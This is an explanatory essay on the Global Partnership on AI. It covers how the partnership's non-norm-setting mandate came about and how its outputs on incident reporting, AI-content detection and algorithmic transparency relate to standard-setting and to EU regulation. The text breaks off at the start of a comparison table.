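# Can Intergovernmental AI Bodies Set Standards? The Global Partnership on AI and the Limits of a Non-Regulatory Mandate

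## GPAI, and the difference between convening, setting standards and regulating

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental initiative in which 46 countries and the European Union work together on the responsible development and use of AI. Fourteen countries and the EU founded it on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). In July 2024 it formed a partnership with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. All the OECD's members now belong to GPAI, along with Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, but China does not. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, a Council of ministers and senior figures from outside government gives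 general direction. The Plenary, the main working body, meets twice a year to approve the work programme, endorse policy documents and decide on new members. A smaller Steering Group prepares proposals between meetings, and OECD staff run the secretariat. More than 500 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society contribute research and technical advice, with centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo. A country that wants to join must formally accept the OECD's Recommendation on AI, win the consent of every existing member and pay €20,000 a year.

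The partnership's abbreviation, GPAI, also often stands for "general-purpose AI", meaning models that can perform many different tasks. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, for instance, refers to an EU code of practice for "general-purpose AI (GPAI)", which the partnership did not produce. The overlap is most confusing in work on AI incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) surveys proposals for "incident reporting systems for GPAI", meaning the models, while the partnership has approved its own incident reporting format. Pronunciation can help in speech, since GPAI (2021) gave the partnership's name as "Gee-Pay". In print, the simplest remedy is to use "GPAI" only for the partnership and write "general-purpose AI" in full.

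### Four things a body can do

GPAI presents itself largely as a place to meet. After its Council met in New Delhi in February 2026, GPAI (2026) described the partnership as a platform through which countries "convene on equal footing", and promised to use its "convening power". Its original Terms of Reference had steered it away from developing norms. This description is easier to assess if we separate four acts that people tend to group together as "governance": convening, advising, setting standards and regulating. Incident reporting provides an example of each.

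Convening means bringing governments and experts together to exchange information, without adopting a text for others to follow. The programme for the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi included one such session, on monitoring and responding to AI incidents, on 18 February 2026. The OECD and GPAI organised it with The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. The OECD's *Turning AI ambition into action* gave the aims as making countries' reports compatible and bridging the approaches of the Global North and South. Officials may well change what they do after such a session, but it produces no common text against which their compliance could be judged.

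Advice is a written view that its readers are free to ignore. One example is the OECD's report *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). Experts discussed its drafts at a series of workshops in 2022 and at six more meetings between March 2023 and February 2024. The report defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. For example, when hospital software recommends the wrong dose, the event is an incident if the patient falls ill and a hazard if a nurse catches the mistake in time.

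The OECD wanted these definitions to clarify the terms "without being overly prescriptive", which is how advice is usually described. Yet the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an article about the same definitions, refers to "standardising definitions and reporting mechanisms". Both descriptions are fair, because a definition in a report is only a suggestion until many governments copy it into their forms. It then functions as a standard, however the report is labelled.

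A standard specifies how to do something each time it comes up. GPAI approved a specification for incident reports by written procedure on 13 December 2024. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains how the OECD developed it. The OECD started with 88 possible criteria from four existing sources, including a public database of AI incidents and an OECD portal on product recalls. It kept ten because they appeared in at least three of the four sources, and added another 19 because they covered important details that the ten had missed. The resulting 29 criteria are fields in a form, many with a fixed menu of answers. Severity, for example, runs from "hazard" to "disaster". These menus would let an official in Brazil compare a count of serious incidents with one from Japan, provided that people in both countries apply the words in the same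 way.

Seven of the fields are mandatory:

- the incident's title
- a description of it
- the AI system's connection to it
- details of the person reporting
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

These seven fields are mandatory only in the sense that a report is incomplete without them. The format doesn't require anyone to file a report. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it are all optional, so a report can satisfy the format without identifying whose system went wrong. That makes some sense for a form open to anyone, including bystanders who don't know who built the system, but it would be a strange choice for a regulator collecting reports from developers. Perset and colleagues expect some reporting schemes to make more of the fields compulsory.

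Regulation consists of legally binding rules backed by an authority that can enforce them. For incident reporting the example comes from the EU's AI Act, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reproduces the relevant words of Article 55(1)(c). The duty falls on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. They must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. The AI Office's full enforcement role dates from 2 August 2026, as ComplexDiscovery noted. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models,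 block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

Filling in the Commission's template and filling in GPAI's form are similar clerical tasks, but a company can ignore GPAI's form without breaking any GPAI rule, while ignoring Article 55 breaks the law.

### What counts as a standard

People often confuse standards with binding product rules, as noted in the *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates standards work in the United States. The handbook uses the definition in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty that aims to stop product rules from becoming needless obstacles to trade. Annex 1 of the agreement defines a standard as a document, approved by a recognised body, that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or production methods. It must be for "common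 and repeated use", and it must be a document "with which compliance is not mandatory". If compliance is mandatory, the document is a "technical regulation".

Under this definition, a document must be voluntary to count as a standard, so an organisation that issues only voluntary texts may still be setting standards.

A body can be non-regulatory and still set standards. It is non-regulatory if it cannot issue and enforce binding rules. That is true of GPAI, but also of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose main work is writing standards. To be non-standard-setting as well, a body must not adopt specifications or statements of expected conduct for others to use repeatedly, which is a much harder condition to meet. A government that wants to keep an international body weak should care far more about this second restriction, since few international bodies were likely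 to get the power to fine companies anyway.

GPAI's reporting format is probably best described as a standard in function, though with a more modest title. It is a standard in the ordinary sense of a published specification for repeated use. GPAI's members approved it, and Perset and colleagues present it as a "global benchmark" that can support both voluntary and mandatory reporting. However, it appeared as a report, which governments do not formally sign up to, and national authorities have so far only been encouraged to test it. It also fits the WTO definition loosely at best, because that definition concerns products and production methods, while the form describes events. The WTO agreement does not settle which organisations count either, since it names no developers of international standards, as the International Trade Centre's *International standards* points out.

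### Policy standards and technical standards

The OECD uses "standard" in another sense when it calls its AI Principles, which its member countries adopted in May 2019, "the first intergovernmental standard on AI". The Principles are an OECD Recommendation, a non-binding legal instrument that the OECD's Council adopts and that non-member countries may also join. A country that formally accepts a Recommendation is an "adherent". Lawyers class such instruments as soft law, meaning agreed texts that state expected conduct without creating legal obligations.

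The Principles are a policy standard, addressed mainly to governments and setting out aims such as transparency, accountability and safety. An engineer could not test a product against them. That requires a technical standard, a detailed specification for products, tests or management systems, which usually comes from bodies such as ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). GPAI's incident format falls between the two. It is meant mainly for public authorities, but its fields are precise enough for a programmer to build a database from them.

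A body that is said not to "set standards" may therefore still set policy standards, even if it sets no technical ones. Diplomats may find this ambiguity convenient, but anyone assessing the body has to ask which kind of standard is meant.

### Legal force and practical effect

Whether a text is legally binding is also a separate question from whether it changes what people do, as the EU's recent timetable shows. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems to follow later. In July 2026 the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports. It postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, this was partly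 so that companies would have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. Legislators therefore delayed binding requirements partly because voluntary documents weren't ready, and those requirements will have been on the statute book for more than three years before any company must meet them.

Something similar may be happening on a smaller scale with incident reports. Article 73 of the AI Act contains a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, which presumably has little practical effect until the postponed rules apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice on draft guidance for that duty, says that the Commission is seeking alignment with the OECD's common reporting framework, the 29-field format that GPAI approved. Seeking alignment is a weaker commitment than copying the fields, and A&O Shearman's *The European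 Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the draft does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk. Still, if the final European form follows the framework, companies will have a legal duty, which GPAI could never have imposed, to answer questions that GPAI's members agreed on. Trade law offers another route, because WTO members must in general base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist.

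This raises two questions about GPAI and similar bodies: what a body's mandate permits, and what effects its texts have once legislators, regulators, companies or trade lawyers take them up. Founding documents can answer only the first question, by setting out which subjects the body covers, what kinds of text it may adopt and how many members must agree. Answering the second requires tracing how each text is used in places where the body has no authority.

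## How GPAI came to say it would not set norms

The partnership that governments founded in June 2020 had a narrower mandate than the one Canada and France had proposed two years earlier. The published drafts of the proposal show what was removed. It is harder to tell who wanted each part removed, because the best-known account of the deal comes from a single American official.

### The panel Canada and France proposed

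Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, announced the idea that became GPAI on 7 June 2018, shortly before a G7 summit. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* called for an "international study group" of government experts and specialists from science, industry and civil society. The group was to work independently, supported by a small permanent structure, and become a reference point for research results and good practice. The statement gave it no role in writing rules. A task force would recommend the group's scope and governance by the end of the year.

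By December 2018 the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, with a larger brief. Under the mandate published by Canada's Prime Minister, the panel would conduct analysis "in order to guide AI policy development" and produce reports and assessments at its members' request. Possible themes included data access, the future of work, and "Governance, Laws and Justice". According to *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020), the panel was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The IPCC cannot give governments orders, but its reports helped establish a consensus about the climate, and a country that disputes them is expected to explain why. An AI panel with that standing could have had considerable influence on policy without issuing rules.

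The plans were most ambitious in spring 2019. On 16 May, Canada and France published a draft Declaration for discussion, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Participating countries would commit to ten shared values, including human rights, transparency, accountability and the protection of democratic institutions. The French economy ministry's business directorate, the Direction générale des Entreprises, also published a draft fact sheet on how the panel would work, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The fact sheet is undated but describes the same structure as the May announcement. It says participating countries would "commit to consider and advance the observations and conclusions" of the panel.

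No later version came as close to setting norms. A list of values that governments promise to uphold is a policy standard, even if the document is called a declaration. The promise to "advance" the panel's conclusions would also have given its reports more weight than ordinary advice, since a government that ignored one would have broken that promise.

Canada expected to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz later that year. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest, but the United States had not.

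### The American refusal

The project did not launch at Biarritz. By January 2020 it had a new name, the Global Partnership on AI, and the support of every G7 member except the United States. Lynne Parker, then the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group "could be too heavy-handed", holding AI back to the point where people would not want to use it. Parker also objected that it would duplicate the work of the OECD, whose AI Principles the United States had already endorsed and which Parker did not consider too restrictive. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, argued that countries that wanted to avoid a Chinese model of AI, with its use for social control, needed "some rules that must be common".

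Parker was more likely worried that others would adopt whatever the group agreed than that its decisions would have legal force. WIRED noted in the same article that the partnership's advice would not be binding and that it would have no means of regulating companies. Kay Mathiesen, who studies computer ethics at Northeastern University, later told the Associated Press that because American technology firms work all over the world, they might have to follow rules developed by the rest of the G7 even if their own government stayed out. This possibility gave Washington reason to dislike the project, but also to join it and influence what it became.

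The reason for the change of name is not entirely clear. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a retrospective on the partnership, attributes it to US membership, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. But the new name was in use almost five months before the United States joined. It may have been an offer made during talks, in which case Brookings is right about the motive but has the order of events wrong. The retrospective also dates the Canadian and French presidencies of the G7 to 2017 and 2018, a year too early, so its dates are less reliable than its account of what governments wanted.

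The link with the OECD also came before American membership. Macron announced in October 2019 that the OECD would host the partnership's secretariat, alongside expert centres in Paris and Montreal, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. France and Canada told WIRED that their latest plans would complement the OECD's AI programmes, which partly answered Parker's complaint about duplication.

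### How the United States joined

The United States took over the G7 presidency in 2020, and by May it had changed its mind and decided to join the partnership. Chafkin (2020) reported on 27 May, in *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China*, that Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, had announced the decision to Bloomberg. Kratsios expected the partnership to study AI and make recommendations, and presented it as a check on China's use of the technology for surveillance.

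The next day, the White House hosted a meeting of G7 science and technology ministers, mainly about COVID-19. The meeting's declaration made the United States the last G7 country to join GPAI, according to Inside Global Tech's *White House Hosts G7 Science and Technology Ministerial on COVID-19* (2020). Kratsios told the Associated Press that American negotiators had worked hard to make clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". According to the AP story, published in Manufacturing Business Technology as *US Joins International AI Panel*, he also said that a year of negotiations and "changes to the group's scope" had brought the United States in.

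This remark is one government's description of a condition it had negotiated, though people sometimes treat it as though it came from GPAI's charter. Kratsios was speaking on the day his government reversed its position, and he had good reason to make the concession sound large. Neither the ministers' declaration of 28 May nor the founding statement of 15 June contains his wording or anything close to it.

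The remark is also hard to reconcile with Kratsios's statement to the Associated Press that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations. A partnership that sets no standards cannot offer an alternative to Chinese standards. At most, it can help its members agree on what to support in other organisations.

GPAI was formally launched on 15 June, the date given in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Establishment of GPAI and Participation* (2020). Some reports give 28 May instead. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), for example, describes the partnership as "formally launched" that day. In their declaration, the G7 ministers (2020) said only that they intended to work together to launch it, and described it as "envisioned under the 2018 and 2019 G7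 Presidencies of Canada and France". Half of the 14 founding countries were outside the G7, including India, Mexico and Singapore, so an understanding among G7 ministers could not have created the partnership on its own.

The UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives some idea of the "changes to the group's scope". It describes the partnership's aim as guiding the responsible development and use of AI through "cutting-edge research and applied activities". It omits the earlier aim of guiding policy development and the promise to advance the body's conclusions, and it replaces the ten values with values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". Governance and law no longer have their own theme, while innovation and commercialisation has become one of four working groups, alongside responsible AI, data governance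 and the future of work.

Concessions to the United States may explain only part of this. The OECD adopted its AI Principles on 22 May 2019, six days after Canada and France published their draft Declaration. The founders then had an agreed text to borrow and little reason to negotiate a second one.

### What the Terms of Reference allowed

The fullest account of GPAI's mandate before the 2024 merger is its revised *Terms of Reference* (2022), which ministers approved in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. Under paragraph 2, belonging to GPAI or taking part in its work creates no "legally binding rights or obligations" in national or international law, which rules out regulation but not standard-setting.

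Paragraph 7 comes closer to Kratsios's formula. GPAI "focuses on" applying AI and implementing the principles reproduced in Annex A, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". The next sentence rules out defence work altogether, stating that GPAI "will not work on issues of national defence". The clause on norms only describes an emphasis, which leaves room for occasional work on them. The word "high-level" narrows the clause further. It plainly covers a new declaration of AI principles, but probably not a checklist for buying hospital software or a form for reporting incidents, both of which put existing principles into practice.

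Kratsios's version therefore excluded more than the Terms did. It ruled out "standard-setting" in general, while the Terms mention "standards" only in Annex A, in passages copied from the OECD. To stop GPAI from writing a detailed technical specification, a member would have had to argue from the general spirit of paragraph 7.

The rules on outputs were probably a bigger obstacle. Under paragraph 8, expert working groups could produce reports, tools and datasets, and make practical recommendations on how to apply AI in line with the principles. The experts served as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Each project had at least three expert leads, who all had to approve its output. The document had to name every expert who approved it, and the working group's experts were solely responsible for it. Every publication also needed a disclaimer identifying whose views it expressed,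 and another explaining that GPAI was separate from the OECD and did not speak for it.

If a working group had written an excellent guide to testing recruitment software for bias, a labour ministry could have used it. But the ministry could not have cited it as something GPAI's governments had agreed on, because they had agreed only to the project. Ministers would have "welcomed and discussed" the guide, in the language of the Terms, but would not have given it the endorsement that turns expert advice into an intergovernmental standard.

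Paragraph 32 allowed ministers to issue "public statements or recommendations" based on the experts' work "when appropriate". It does not confine those recommendations to technical matters, so ministers could have recommended policies to governments, which would in effect have set a policy standard. It also does not require unanimity. Under the general voting rule, ministers voted only if someone objected, and decided by a two-thirds majority. In a council of 30 members, 20 could have adopted a recommendation even if the other ten, including the United States, objected. The objectors could have cited paragraph 7 in their argument, but they could not have used it to veto the recommendation.

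### Which clauses date from 2020

Because ministers revised the Terms in 2022, the later text does not prove what the founders agreed, but other documents show that several of its main features were in place before then. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) refers to Terms of Reference with an Annex A of AI principles. It also describes a Council with final authority, a two-thirds vote on new members and experts who would develop "annual reports and recommendations".

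The same document gives GPAI the task of assessing scientific, technical and socio-economic information on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", along with options for "adaptation and mitigation". This wording appears almost unchanged in the 2022 Terms. The IPCC describes its own role in nearly identical language, which GPAI kept even though its name no longer echoed the climate panel's.

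The original Terms also set out each working group's purpose. A data governance paper republished by GPAI (2025) quotes one of these mandates, which was to "collate evidence, shape research, undertake applied AI projects and provide expertise". The mandate is missing from the 2022 Terms but was circulating by March 2021, so it almost certainly comes from the first version. It describes the work of a research body and does not include drafting rules.

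Paragraph 7's contrast between application and norms is harder to date, because neither the founding statement nor the FAQ contains it. It probably goes back to the beginning, at least in substance, because the ministers' 2022 declaration does not mention a new limit on the mandate. The declaration, which ActuIA published in translation, presents the revision as a way to improve dialogue between members and experts and to prepare a system for funding projects.

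But the revision moved power towards governments. In 2021 the Steering Committee, which drew up work plans and established working groups, had five government representatives and six from outside government. The 2022 Terms gave each side six. They also gave an Executive Council made up only of governments the power to create working groups and approve projects. Any experts who hoped to stretch the mandate by choosing ambitious projects now needed officials to agree.

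### Law, politics or a division of labour

GPAI described itself as a body that does not develop norms. It may have been stating a legal limit, keeping a political promise to the United States, or leaving that work to the OECD.

GPAI did lack legal power. It had no treaty behind it, and joining was simple. In the EU's case, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2021) records that member states agreed to let the European Commission sign a letter of intent. But a lack of legal power cannot explain why GPAI kept away from norms, since the OECD's AI Principles are norms that are not binding either. The restriction was also not permanent, because two-thirds of the ministers could amend the Terms.

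There is better evidence that the self-description was a political promise. The United States objected to the original plan, the plan changed, and the American official in charge gave the changes as the reason for joining. But the self-description outlasted the first Trump administration, which suggests it was not only a favour to that administration. The Terms that ministers approved nearly two years after the administration left office in January 2021 include the contrast between application and norms. According to Brookings, some large European countries had also insisted from the outset that norm-setting belonged to officials with formal mandates, working through bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission.

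A division of labour between GPAI and the OECD best fits the documents. The founding statement pairs "GPAI's scientific and technical work" with "the international AI policy leadership provided by the OECD". Under the 2022 Terms, the OECD was invited to join every expert working group, partly so that GPAI would not duplicate the OECD's programme, and the secretariat kept the OECD's digital policy committee informed about the direction of GPAI's projects. According to Brookings, governments had a slogan for the arrangement, "from policy to practice".

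This arrangement was also a convenient way to keep the promise. The United States belonged to the OECD, had endorsed its Principles and found them tolerable. Leaving norms to the OECD meant that GPAI could not produce a stricter set. Brookings reports that the United States supported placing GPAI's secretariat at the OECD and suggested the Principles as GPAI's foundation. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, and they kept control of the two centres that organised the expert work, so each side could regard the result as roughly what it had asked for.

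Many of the people doing GPAI's work understood it differently. According to Brookings, the experts who joined expected to make policy recommendations and take part in international policymaking, and the mismatch frustrated them. GPAI's own publicity may have encouraged this expectation. A presentation from its first year (GPAI, 2020) describes cooperation on "applied AI issues" and, in the same sentence, an ambition to "shape the global agenda" on responsible AI.

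Outsiders also thought that the partnership might end up setting standards in practice. PwC's *令和2年度規制改革推進のための国際連携事業* (2021), a study for Japan's economy ministry, appeared ten months after Kratsios's assurance. It considered how international AI policy could affect Japanese companies, both through formal standards bodies such as ISO and through discussions in forums such as GPAI, which could produce de facto international standards. The study followed GPAI's working groups through their first year and recommended that Japan keep monitoring them and contribute its own examples of AI in use. It also found that the future-of-work group planned, in the longer term, to write guidelines for policymakers and company managers.

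### Endorsing norms that GPAI did not write

GPAI required its members to accept norms, even if it developed none of its own. To join, a country had to endorse the values in the OECD Recommendation on AI, either by adhering to the Recommendation or by accepting the principles in Annex A. The choice made little practical difference, because the annex copies the relevant sections of the Recommendation word for word. GPAI asked applicants about both routes on its application form. On its website, it said that commitment to these values was what brought members together "first and foremost".

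The 2022 Terms attached a penalty to the requirement. Either the Steering Committee or the Executive Council could vote by simple majority to review whether a member was acting consistently with the values. In the Steering Committee, the six experts and one government representative would have been enough for a majority. The member could submit its side for a written report, and ministers could then end its membership by a two-thirds vote. The OECD's Recommendation has no such penalty for a country that accepts it and then ignores it.

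So GPAI could in principle expel a government for disregarding norms that the OECD, a separate organisation, had written. This makes sense if GPAI's task was to put the OECD's Principles into practice, since members had to agree on what they were implementing. But it also means that the partnership was never neutral about norms. One of the principles in Annex A asks governments to promote "consensus-driven global technical standards" for AI, so every country that joined had agreed that someone should write such standards.

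## What GPAI produced, and what joining the OECD changed

Until mid-2024, GPAI worked mainly through projects that its experts proposed and carried out on a yearly cycle. Under GPAI's 2022 Terms, the cycle began with broad themes. Experts suggested some of these, the government due to chair GPAI the following year turned the themes into a proposal, and ministers approved the final list. Working groups then proposed projects, and the Steering Committee combined them into a work plan, which the Executive Council had to approve.

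A support centre organised each project's meetings, handled its money and hired outside researchers. The experts sent drafts to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council for comment, but the final text remained their own. GPAI's full body of experts reviewed the finished report before it reached ministers.

GPAI did not pay its experts, and it kept its OECD-based secretariat out of the "technical or substantive aspects" of their work. Members and outside donors could fund individual projects. If a support centre planned to accept significant money or help from outside, it had to tell governments in advance, and any one of them could block the contribution by objecting.

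### The proposal for AI detection tools

In 2023, researchers in GPAI's project on social media governance called for a new law on AI-generated content. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* that a developer should have to demonstrate a reliable tool for detecting a generative model's output before releasing the model to the public. The developer would then have to make the tool freely available. The paper's 12 authors included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

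Knott and colleagues wanted to put the duty on developers because detectors that only examine a finished text or image become less reliable as AI output becomes more humanlike. A developer can make detection more reliable by adding a hidden watermark, or by keeping a private log of everything the model produces and checking new material against it, much as universities check essays for plagiarism. A teacher could then upload an essay and get an estimate of the likelihood that a model wrote it. The draft AI Act already required people who spread deepfakes to label them, but they pointed out that the public could not rely on those people to obey.

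This proposal for binding legislation came from experts in a partnership that was supposed to leave policy to others. The Terms of Reference didn't prohibit them from making it, but they couldn't speak for GPAI. A footnote describes both this paper and an earlier version published by GPAI as the authors' personal opinions.

The final AI Act adopts the rule's central idea, that whoever provides the generator is responsible for making its output detectable, but in a weaker form. Article 50(2), quoted in full in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi et al., 2024), requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods have to be reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", with some allowance for cost. Article 50(2) does not require providers to have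 a working detector before release or to give the public a free tool.

GPAI's experts probably had some influence on this outcome, but as one group among several. Knott and colleagues describe their proposal, "along with some allied efforts", as influential in the EU and the US. The best evidence is a small detail in Recital 133, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which lists "logging methods" among the possible techniques. Knott and colleagues had argued for logging when most attention was on watermarks. But the recital also lists watermarks, metadata and cryptographic proof of where content came from, which other groups had promoted. Knott and colleagues are also judging their own success, and testimony from someone who negotiated the Act would be more convincing.

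GPAI itself deserves even less of the credit. Bengio and Russell testified at a US Senate hearing where much of the discussion was about identifying AI-generated content, and researchers of their standing can reach legislators without an intergovernmental partnership. GPAI gave the group a project to work in and published the first version of the proposal.

The case also shows why the experts wanted a law. Knott and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had an effective detector for ChatGPT's text for two years but did not release it. One obstacle was a survey in which nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it supported reliable detection and a rival product did not. Under a voluntary GPAI guideline, companies that complied would still have risked losing customers to those that did not.

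Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking and detection duty, according to Conventus Law. An EU code of practice now sets out the duty in more detail. But a critique published by Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, argues that Article 50(2) treats detection as a technical problem that can be fixed, when it depends on context and politics and needs continuing coordination among many parties. If the critique is right, its objection also applies to the GPAI experts' proposal.

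### Algorithmic transparency in Chile and the UK

A second project dealt with the software that public bodies use to make or support decisions about people. In Chile, for example, when too many children apply to a state-funded school, an algorithm gives each applicant a random number that helps decide who gets a place. Families who miss out may want to know how the algorithm works, so some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use.

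Two GPAI experts, Juan David Gutiérrez and Alison Gillwald, led the project with support from CEIMIA, GPAI's centre in Montreal. The project produced three reports in 2024. The first surveyed 75 active registers around the world, 37 of them in the United States, and found that most listed only a few systems and gave little detail. The second compared Chile, the EU and the UK. The third, *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024), offers recommendations and a decision tree to help governments choose between publishing information in advance and releasing it on request. It came out in November 2024, after the merger with the OECD, but the team had planned it before the merger, so it carried a notice that the members of GPAI and the OECD had not approved it.

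Ideas on the subject seem to have travelled mainly from Chile to GPAI. Chile's transparency council adopted recommendations in 2024 and published them on 30 August, almost three months before the GPAI report. Arriagada and Garrido, who work at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Santiago, explain that the recommendations grew out of the council's work with a laboratory at the university, which began with a study in 2021.

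The council originally planned to issue a regulation, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation. It was developing this "General Instruction", due in 2023, with funding from the innovation laboratory of the Inter-American Development Bank Group. The recommendations it published in 2024 were voluntary instead, and few agencies have followed them. Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026) examined ten central government bodies that had set up a section for algorithms on their transparency websites. Only three had published any information there about their systems. In reply to formal requests, nine bodies told the council that they were using such systems, and six of those nine had not set up the section.

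The UK was also well ahead of GPAI. It first published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing a public body's algorithms, in November 2021. The standard became compulsory in central government in March 2024, according to Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Departments and other public bodies had published 59 records by May 2025, and the total later reached 125.

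Later work gives GPAI a better claim to influence. In 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology formed a partnership with CEIMIA, partly to refine the template and write practical guidance for public bodies, according to CEIMIA's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*. Many of the experts who advised on the UK standard had worked on the GPAI project. Their input led to recommendations that the government is considering for a future update, according to the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*. If the government accepts them, people from a GPAI project will have helped rewrite a form that British officials must fill in. GPAI needed no power over the UK for this, because the UK had made the form compulsory itself and then asked for help.

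### Control, money and mission

In his Brookings retrospective on GPAI's first four years, Andrew Wyckoff argues that the partnership produced few useful outputs because two countries controlled it, its funding was unstable and people understood its mission differently. Its clearest success was diplomatic, since it grew from 15 founding members to 29, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal.

The complaint about control concerns the centres in Montreal and Paris, which organised all the substantive work. Other governments therefore saw GPAI as belonging to Canada and France, and institutions elsewhere had no clear way to contribute. Relying on national centres also made it harder to raise money, because governments can pay an international organisation such as the OECD fairly easily but find it almost impossible to fund another government's national centre. GPAI had also attracted members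 with the expectation that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. According to Wyckoff, the resulting uncertainty caused frequent staff turnover.

Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. By 2024, each member's contribution to GPAI's secretariat was €54,000. If all 29 members had paid, the secretariat would have received about €1.6 million a year, far below even $5 million. The comparison is rough, because Canada and France also paid for their own centres and some projects had separate funding. Still, none of that money was guaranteed for five years, as Wyckoff recommends.

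Wyckoff thinks that perhaps GPAI's most basic problem was that governments and experts expected different things of it. An annual report from GPAI's experts supports this account. The chair of the expert group, who had held the post for two years, wrote in the report that GPAI's role to "uphold global accountability and set the standards" for AI had never been more important. The American negotiators of 2020 had joined on the understanding that GPAI would not have this role.

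Wyckoff, however, is not a neutral judge. Before writing for Brookings, Wyckoff ran the OECD directorate responsible for AI, the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, and the article concludes that joining the OECD will solve GPAI's problems. People who worked on GPAI's projects describe particular outputs more favourably, as Knott and colleagues do for their detection proposal and CEIMIA does for its work with the UK. But these accounts cover individual projects and do not address Wyckoff's points about money and control.

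GPAI's weak mandate probably caused less of its trouble than one might expect. Brookings contrasts GPAI's record with the OECD's over the same period, which included a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and early work on tracking incidents. At least the last two were the kind of practical tools that GPAI's Terms allowed. The OECD produced them first because it had permanent staff, a reliable budget and committees through which governments could take up the results.

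The mandate mattered more once a report was finished. With more money, GPAI's experts could have written more reports like the one on algorithmic transparency, but governments would still have had no part in approving them. But a power to adopt norms would have helped little if the secretariat could not keep its staff.

### How the merger came about

GPAI's arrangement with the OECD nearly lapsed before governments agreed on a replacement. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under a memorandum with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members tried but failed to negotiate a new one that year, according to a concept note later sent to ministers (GPAI, 2024). The note gives no reason. Members supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, and set up a working group of 18 governments to find a longer-term solution.

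The group met five times between January and May 2024 and offered two options. GPAI could keep its existing structure and find a secretariat outside the OECD, or it could join with the OECD in a new partnership that kept the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the partnership on 7 March. On 4 June it approved a detailed proposal, subject to clarifications about the support centres. One member then asked for more detail on equal treatment and control of the budget. Ministers were sent the final text on 26 June and had until 28 June to respond, with silence counted as approval. Under the 2022 Terms, members normally had two weeks to object.

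The choice was something of a reversal. At their December 2023 summit, ministers had promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity", and GPAI (2024) repeated the phrase in the July 2024 New Delhi declaration, which announced the partnership with the OECD. Finding a secretariat elsewhere would have fitted that promise better, but it would have meant paying for one, whereas the merger removed the cost of two overlapping secretariats. The partnership kept the name GPAI, which ministers confirmed in Belgrade in December 2024 "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

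### What changed in the rules

The concept note changed how GPAI writes and approves its documents, as well as how it pays for its staff. The main differences from the 2022 Terms are these:

| | 2022 Terms | 2024 concept note |
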